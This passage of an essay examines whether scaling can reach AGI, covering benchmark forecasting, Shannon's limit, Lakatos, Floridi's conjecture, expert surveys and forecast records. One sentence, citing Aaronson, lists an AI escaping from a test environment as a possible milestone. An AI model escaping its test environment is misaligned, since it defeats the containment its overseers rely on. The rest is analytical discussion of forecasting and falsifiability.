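where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and A and α are constants for each test. If some increase in computation halves the left-hand side, for instance, a score of 25 percent rises to 50 percent, and the same increase again takes it to 71 percent. This team at Apple predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation than those in the fit. The average error over 12 tests was 2 percentage points, but it was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so the method predicts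 how an ability improves once it has begun to show, not when it first appears.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for progress that test scores miss by measuring how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the next step when given the earlier ones. Using measurements from early in the training of one model with 7 billion parameters, they predicted its scores after about 18 times more training. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from ordinary loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computation. The tests were fairly easy and multiple-choice, and the team has not tried such forecasts on harder reasoning.

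*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) goes furthest towards predicting abilities that small models appear to lack. When every small model scores close to zero, researchers have no trend to extrapolate. The paper's method is to give the models hints, which turn each test into a series of easier versions. Scores rise smoothly with the amount of help, so even small models' scores help predict results on the original test. Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, the researchers predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23 to within 3 points of its actual 25.9 percent. An ordinary scaling law predicted a score 13 points too low, and was still 12 points off after they added models trained with up to 10^22 operations.

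| Forecast | Increase in computation | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, 12 tests | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 on average |
| Patel and colleagues, ten tests | About 18 times, within one training run | 2.4 on average |
| *Hinted Scaling Laws*, GSM8K | 1,000 times | Less than 3 |

The errors are not directly comparable, because the tests and models differ. Across three sets of problems, from school mathematics to very hard expert questions, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Without hints, extrapolating this far is usually unreliable. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts on one test were useful only if they included models whose computation was within about a factor of 100 of the target model's.

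The strong hypothesis is therefore more testable than it was when Rushing and Gomez-Lavin criticised it in 2024. A supporter can now name a test, a training method and an amount of computation, and predict a score that could turn out to be wrong. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) comes close to doing this. It used small models to choose the size of a model that should match a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a set of tests, then trained that model with eight times more computation than any model in the fit. Both the model's loss and its test score fell on the predicted curves.

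But the forecasts work for particular tests and training methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining can substantially change the scores of models pretrained with the same amount of computation, and the leading models of 2026 rely heavily on such training. Forecasters also need to know in advance what to test, so they can't use the forecasts to discover abilities that nobody has thought of.

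An accurate forecast of a test score might not predict the ability people care about. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, which is evidence that the tests measure something general. Language models develop differently from people, so the same tests may not measure the same thing in them. A model that reaches a human score on GSM8K exactly when forecast has matched people only at school mathematics problems. Predicting AGI would require forecasts for a much wider range of tasks, and evidence that success on those tests carries over to work outside them.

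## What a testable theory of the limits of scaling would state

Most claims that scaling has a limit can't be proven wrong, because they don't specify the system, the test or the date. A forecast that a particular model will score 26 percent on a particular test is specific enough to check. Other sciences, such as the study of communication, have limits that are also precise enough to check.

### Shannon's limit

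In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a noisy communication channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information with as few errors as one likes. For a channel with a bandwidth of B hertz and the simplest kind of random noise, the capacity in bits per second is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. An old telephone line has a bandwidth of about 3,000 hertz. If the signal is 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, the capacity is 3,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 30,000 bits a second. Below that rate, a suitable code can make errors as rare as anyone wants. Above it, no code can.

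Anyone can check this limit by measuring the bandwidth and the noise and counting the bits that arrive correctly. A modem that reliably delivered 40,000 bits a second over such a line would show that the formula did not describe the line. In the late 1990s, modems began receiving up to 56,000 bits a second over ordinary telephone lines because the internet provider's end had a digital connection to the telephone network. That connection removed a major source of noise, which raised the signal-to-noise ratio above the one in the old calculation. Because Shannon had stated his assumptions, engineers could work out which of them had changed.

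The formula also shows how slow returns can be. Each doubling of the signal's power adds only about 3,000 bits a second to this line, and doubling the rate takes about 1,000 times more power. But the rate can keep rising without limit as long as the power can.

In *Breaking news*, Marcus argues from a similar pattern that scaling will never lead to AGI. He cites a finding that models trained on pictures and text need exponentially more data to keep improving by the same amount. That is a good reason to expect scaling to become expensive, but to show that it has a limit short of AGI, he would need to say how much data there can be and what score AGI requires. He writes that there will never be enough data, but gives neither number.

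### Seven requirements

A theory that scaling alone cannot produce AGI would need most of what Shannon supplied. It would also need something that Shannon did not, an explanation of why people escape the limit, since the theory is supposed to show that machines cannot match them. Each requirement is missing from at least one well-known argument:

| Requirement | What Shannon supplied | An argument that lacks it |
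|---|---|---|
| A target that anyone can measure | Bits received correctly per second | Bender and Koller's claim that form alone cannot in principle teach meaning, which no test score could refute |
| A class of systems fixed in advance | Every possible code for the channel | Marcus's claim about scaling, which leaves open what would count as an "alternative" approach |
| A bound on resources | Bandwidth and signal power | The Ingenia theorem, which gives no size at which learning becomes infeasible |
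| A derivation that connects the resources to the target | A mathematical proof | Landgrebe and Smith's step from non-ergodic data to the absence of any adequate model |
| A reason people escape the limit | None needed, as the limit applies to people too | Schlereth's infinite choice barrier, which would exclude people from general intelligence |
| Agreement with what systems already do | Real channels obey the limit | LeCun's argument that small errors must ruin long answers |
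| A prediction made before the result | Maximum rates for lines that nobody had built | Apple's puzzle experiment, which found where accuracy collapsed but had no theory to predict it |

Several of these arguments assume that general intelligence means solving a problem in full, though their defenders seldom say so. The Ingenia theorem requires one method to learn every distribution, and Schlereth requires a good answer to every problem. People do neither, but they cope with the cases they usually meet, and a machine that did the same would match them.

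To show that a weakness of existing neural networks belongs to the whole class, a critic has to identify something that stays the same as networks grow. People often assume the weakness is general without doing this. Neural networks do have trouble with cases unlike their training data, for example, but how much trouble depends on the network, the data and the training. The theorems about fixed depth meet the requirement, because a single pass has the same number of layers however long the text is. They are among the few arguments that establish a real limit, although a narrow one.

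Supporters of scaling have to meet most of the same requirements, which the usual form of the strong scaling hypothesis does not.

### How each side can avoid refutation

In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule out something that people could observe. "All swans are white" rules out black swans. Someone who sees a black swan and insists that it isn't really a swan can keep the claim, but the claim no longer rules anything out.

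Imre Lakatos, a later philosopher of science, thought this too strict as a description of good science. When Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws, they kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They worked out where that planet had to be, and in 1846 found Neptune within one degree of the spot. When Mercury strayed from its calculated path, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without Vulcan.

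Lakatos concluded that scientists may protect the core of a theory by changing other assumptions, as long as the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. He called a line of research "progressive" if its changes meet this condition and "degenerating" if they only explain away failures.

A sceptic can protect the claim that scaling cannot reach AGI by no longer counting a method as scaling once it succeeds. Reinforcement learning is the obvious example. Excluding it is fair if the sceptic did so from the start, and someone who predicted in 2020 that pretraining alone would make little progress on the first ARC-AGI puzzles was largely right. But a sceptic who said that deep learning would fail, then narrowed this to pretraining after a system with reinforcement learning succeeded, has made a weaker claim and should say so.

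In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that AI will do something, then insist after it happens that nobody ever denied it, and name some other feat that would change their minds. His examples of such feats include escaping from a test environment and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

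Lakatos's test helps to separate evasions from legitimate changes. When OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the unreleased model behind them might be a real step towards AGI, or might be a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, "with no generality whatsoever". He also objected, reasonably, that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor how often the model failed.

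If the explanation from Lean is right, training of this kind should bring little improvement on tasks that software cannot check, such as judging whether a business plan is sound. A sceptic who names such tasks now, and is right about the next few models, will have learned more about the limits of the method than one who waits for the results and then points to whatever the models still do badly.

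Supporters of scaling can protect their view by answering every failure with a request for more scale. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the appeal to unpredictable new abilities "an empty check that yields no empirical cash". They suggest that researchers register predictions in advance and use several measures, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one later. Supporters' claim that more scale will be enough for a task can be proved wrong only if they say how much more, such as ten times the computation.

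### Floridi's trade-off between certainty and scope

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, is one of the few attempts to state a limit on AI as an inequality. The idea behind it is familiar. A pocket calculator is always right but can do very little, while a language model can respond to almost anything but sometimes makes mistakes. Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, conjectures that no system can escape this trade-off:

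C(M) × S(M) ≤ k

Here M is an AI system and k is a constant shared by all systems. C(M), the certainty, is 1 minus the system's error rate on its worst input. It is 1 for a system that is always right and 0 for one that always fails on at least one input. S(M), the scope, is the Kolmogorov complexity of the set of possible inputs plus that of the set of possible outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a set is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

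Floridi supports the conjecture with several established results, including the no-free-lunch theorems and the impossibility of a general method for verifying programs. He presents it as open and suspects it will turn out to be an empirical regularity rather than a theorem. The conjecture is better than most arguments against scaling in that he says what would refute it: a system with both essentially perfect reliability and wide-ranging competence.

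However, these definitions have implausible consequences. In a footnote, Floridi says k is less than 1. But a program's length is a whole number of bits, so a system with perfect certainty would need a scope of zero. A scope of only 1,000 bits would force the certainty below 0.001, so the system would have to fail on its worst input more than 99.9 percent of the time. Floridi's own example of a highly reliable system, the proof checker Coq, breaks the bound if it never makes a mistake.

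Allowing a larger k does not help. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the 1,024 strings of 10 bits belongs to a set. There are 2^1,024 possible sets and too few short programs to describe them all, so most of the sets need a program about 1,024 bits long. A program that only copies strings from such a set is always right, so its certainty is 1. Its inputs and outputs are the same set, so its scope is about 2,048 bits. With strings of 20 bits, the scope would be about two million bits. Long enough strings can raise the scope above any k.

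The same example shows that S does not measure breadth. The set of all 20-bit strings is larger than any random selection from it, but a very short program can describe the full set. By this measure, a language model that accepts any text could have a narrower scope than a program that only copies a few hundred random strings.

Floridi could answer that the conjecture covers only "sufficiently expressive" systems, and that a copying program is not one. The restriction is sensible, but he explains the phrase only as meaning systems "of practical and theoretical interest". Without a definition, a defender could dismiss any counterexample as uninteresting, a kind of defense Popper warned against.

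No one can measure the two quantities for a real system either. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Testing can find bad inputs, but it can't show that it has found the worst one. A request for a poem also has no single correct answer to compare with the output. Floridi mentions Alberto Messina's suggestion to replace Kolmogorov complexity with Shannon's measure of information. Researchers could estimate that from data if they first agreed on how often each input occurs.

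Even a repaired version might not count against AGI. Any wide enough range of questions would include one that a given person always gets wrong. That person's certainty over the range is then 0, so the inequality holds whatever their scope. A machine could satisfy the inequality in the same way and still match people.

Floridi's practical advice does not depend on the inequality. He recommends reporting how many situations a system covers alongside how reliable it is, and surrounding a small, verified core with broader but less reliable components. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, by the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude, is a good example of the second idea. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community verified the proof. Claude can make mistakes on a vast range of subjects, but the checker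 would reject a mistake in a formal proof.

Researchers could also turn the conjecture into a claim about scaling by measuring average error on a fixed collection of tasks and counting the kinds of task a system can attempt. They could then test whether larger models only trade accuracy for breadth or can gain one without losing the other. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, and much better on most, so a new model can gain breadth without becoming less accurate. To attribute such a gain to scale, researchers would have to hold the training method fixed.

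### A testable version of "scaling cannot produce causal reasoning"

Even a vague claim can usually become testable if someone fills in the missing parts. "Scaling cannot produce causal reasoning" leaves open which systems it covers, what they would have to do and how long everyone should wait. One way of filling the gaps is this:

| Part | A possible choice |
|---|---|
| Systems | Transformers trained only to predict the next token of text published before November 2022, with no reinforcement learning, no tools and no changes to their parameters afterwards |
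| Resources | Up to 10^26 operations for training and 100,000 tokens of written reasoning for each question |
| Test | 1,000 simulated devices with randomly chosen hidden wiring. The model reads a record of each device running undisturbed, chooses 20 experiments, sees the results and predicts the effect of a new intervention |
| Comparison | 200 adults who get the same information and each try 50 of the devices |
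| Threshold | The median adult's score |
| Date | 31 December 2028 |

The claim then becomes that no system of this kind will reach the median adult's score on this test by the end of 2028. Other numbers would work just as well, as long as both sides agree on them before anyone runs the test.

Each choice rules out a way to explain away the result. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so the cut-off date excludes most text written by other models, which might have learned about causes in some other way. Because the wiring is random, no model can have memorised the answers. Without the experiments, the records might fit several different wirings, and people couldn't tell which was right either. The model doesn't need tools to run an experiment, since it can write down its choice and read the result.

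As a control, the examiners should also ask an easier question about each device that only requires noticing a pattern, such as which light is usually on when the red one is. A model that fails these questions too may have misunderstood the format. If models learn patterns but not causes from text, as the sceptic believes, scores on the easier questions should rise as training computation grows from 10^23 to 10^26 operations, while scores on questions about interventions barely change. A supporter should predict roughly how much computation will close the gap. These predictions concern a trend, so they could start to fail long before 2028.

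If the scores are near 80 percent, chance alone could move a model's result on 1,000 devices by about 2.5 percentage points either way, so both sides should decide beforehand how to treat a near tie.

Testing the claim would also require someone to train the model. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations would train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. The run would use about a fifth of the estimated computation for xAI's Grok 4, so a large developer could afford it. Every developer already has pretrained models that have not gone through reinforcement learning, but those have often been trained on text generated by other models and so would not qualify.

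If one of these models passed, the sceptic's claim would be false. If they all failed, the claim would hold for this budget and this kind of text, and the trend in the scores would show whether a larger budget was likely to help. A pass by GPT-6 Astra would not refute the claim, because its training included reinforcement learning.

### What the AAAI survey measured

Sceptics often appeal to expert opinion rather than to a theory. They usually cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. According to The Decoder, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

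The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents. About 67 percent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 percent worked in corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions about, and slightly over 55 percent answered questions on reasoning and 31 percent on robots and other AI with a body. The 76 percent therefore probably comes from far fewer than 475 people.

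The survey question may also cover more than scaling, because "current approaches" in early 2025 could include reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, which leading developers had already adopted. On that reading, the respondents doubted much more than pretraining. Those who had only pretraining in mind made a claim that the systems of 2026 do not test. The survey also asked what was likely, so even unanimous agreement would have been a forecast, not a proof.

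Another result is more specific but no easier to check. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 percent estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. But there is no clear way to count techniques. For example, if a neural network writes a logical proof and a symbolic program checks it, nobody can say what percentage of the system is symbolic.

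Expert estimates of when AGI will arrive also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* describes a survey in which median estimates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether researchers were asked about human-level machine intelligence or the automation of labour. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The review adds that nobody can have a track record of predicting AGI itself, so it is hard to know how far to trust these estimates.

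### How dated forecasts have done

Forecasts about particular tests and events do have a record. In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of them with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most and still often too low:

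| Forecast | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes tasks that take people three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
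| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem by about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 | September 2026 |

The last miss is the most striking, because these researchers had published at the leading conferences. Todd gave the event a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027. He reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to foresee the progress in mathematics, and that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, was a similar surprise. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof arrived, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

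Short-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual result was 40.7 percent. Forecasts were about 13 percentage points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on a test of hacking. Todd blames many of his errors on not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

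Some supporters of scaling have predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists as failures Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90 percent of code that year, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled came true, which was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its success rate is a poor guide to forecasts in general. Todd found that company leaders' six-month predictions typically came true within 6 to 18 months.

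Many statements about AGI can't be proven wrong. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei has said that it "could come as early as 2026", which is compatible with any later date. The journalist Kevin Roose, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, forecast that a company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. OpenAI's "Welcome to the AGI era" comes close to fulfilling this. Roose's forecast is easy to check because it concerns what a company announces, but such an announcement doesn't establish that the model is an AGI.

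LeCun's central prediction has no deadline either. Fortune reports that he told a news agency in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he still considered them a dead end in July 2026. In Seoul that October, he granted that they do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world. *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he pointed to the lack of fully self-driving cars. LeCun thus separates the tasks where he expects language models to succeed from those where he expects them to fail. To make this a test, he would need to say which physical tasks they will still fail at, and until when.

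LeCun has come closer to a testable theory with a direct comparison. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study he and Randall Balestriero produced in late October. They report that a small model with well-chosen training data represents the world better than a language model 660 times larger. Other researchers can repeat this comparison. If the result holds up, it is evidence that data or method can make up for smaller size, but not that a larger model could never do the same.

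### What a failed forecast refutes

A forecast rests on several assumptions, and if it fails, we learn only that at least one of them was wrong. Musk's deadline passed without an AI smarter than every human, but that doesn't show that scaling has a limit. He may have been wrong about the speed of progress, the available computation or the difficulty of the task. Likewise, the researchers who didn't expect a major mathematical result until 2054 were badly wrong about the date, but some of them may be right that AGI needs a new kind of architecture.

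A failed forecast is more informative if the forecast follows from a theory. If a theory implies that no neural network can contribute to a proof unlike those in its training data, a single such contribution refutes the theory. The same event makes a critic who only had a hunch that it wouldn't happen soon less credible the next time they have a hunch, but it doesn't affect any separate argument.

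Forecasts that give probabilities have to be judged differently. Events with a 7 percent chance happen about one time in 14, so Todd's miss on the Millennium Prize problem does not prove that 7 percent was unreasonable. It does favour, by a factor of about seven, a forecaster who had said 50 percent over one who had said 7 percent. Several misses do not always multiply this evidence, because they can share a cause. For example, anyone who underestimated the trend after 2024 was likely to guess too low on all three of mathematics, programming and revenue.

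Most of these forecasts also concern what AI will do by any method, not just scaling. Todd's original case for rapid progress relied on pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation when answering and software that lets models act as agents. Its success therefore supports scaling in the broad sense but does little to test whether scaling alone is enough. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) makes a related point. He calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and argues that an AGI would not have needed him.

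That is a fair reading of what the proof establishes, and it suggests a better forecast. Marcus could name a class of open problems and predict that no AI system will solve one without a mathematician's guidance before a given date. He could make a separate forecast for models that have only been pretrained. Developers have little commercial reason to test the second forecast because they want to build the best system they can, so someone interested in the answer would probably have to pay for the experiment.
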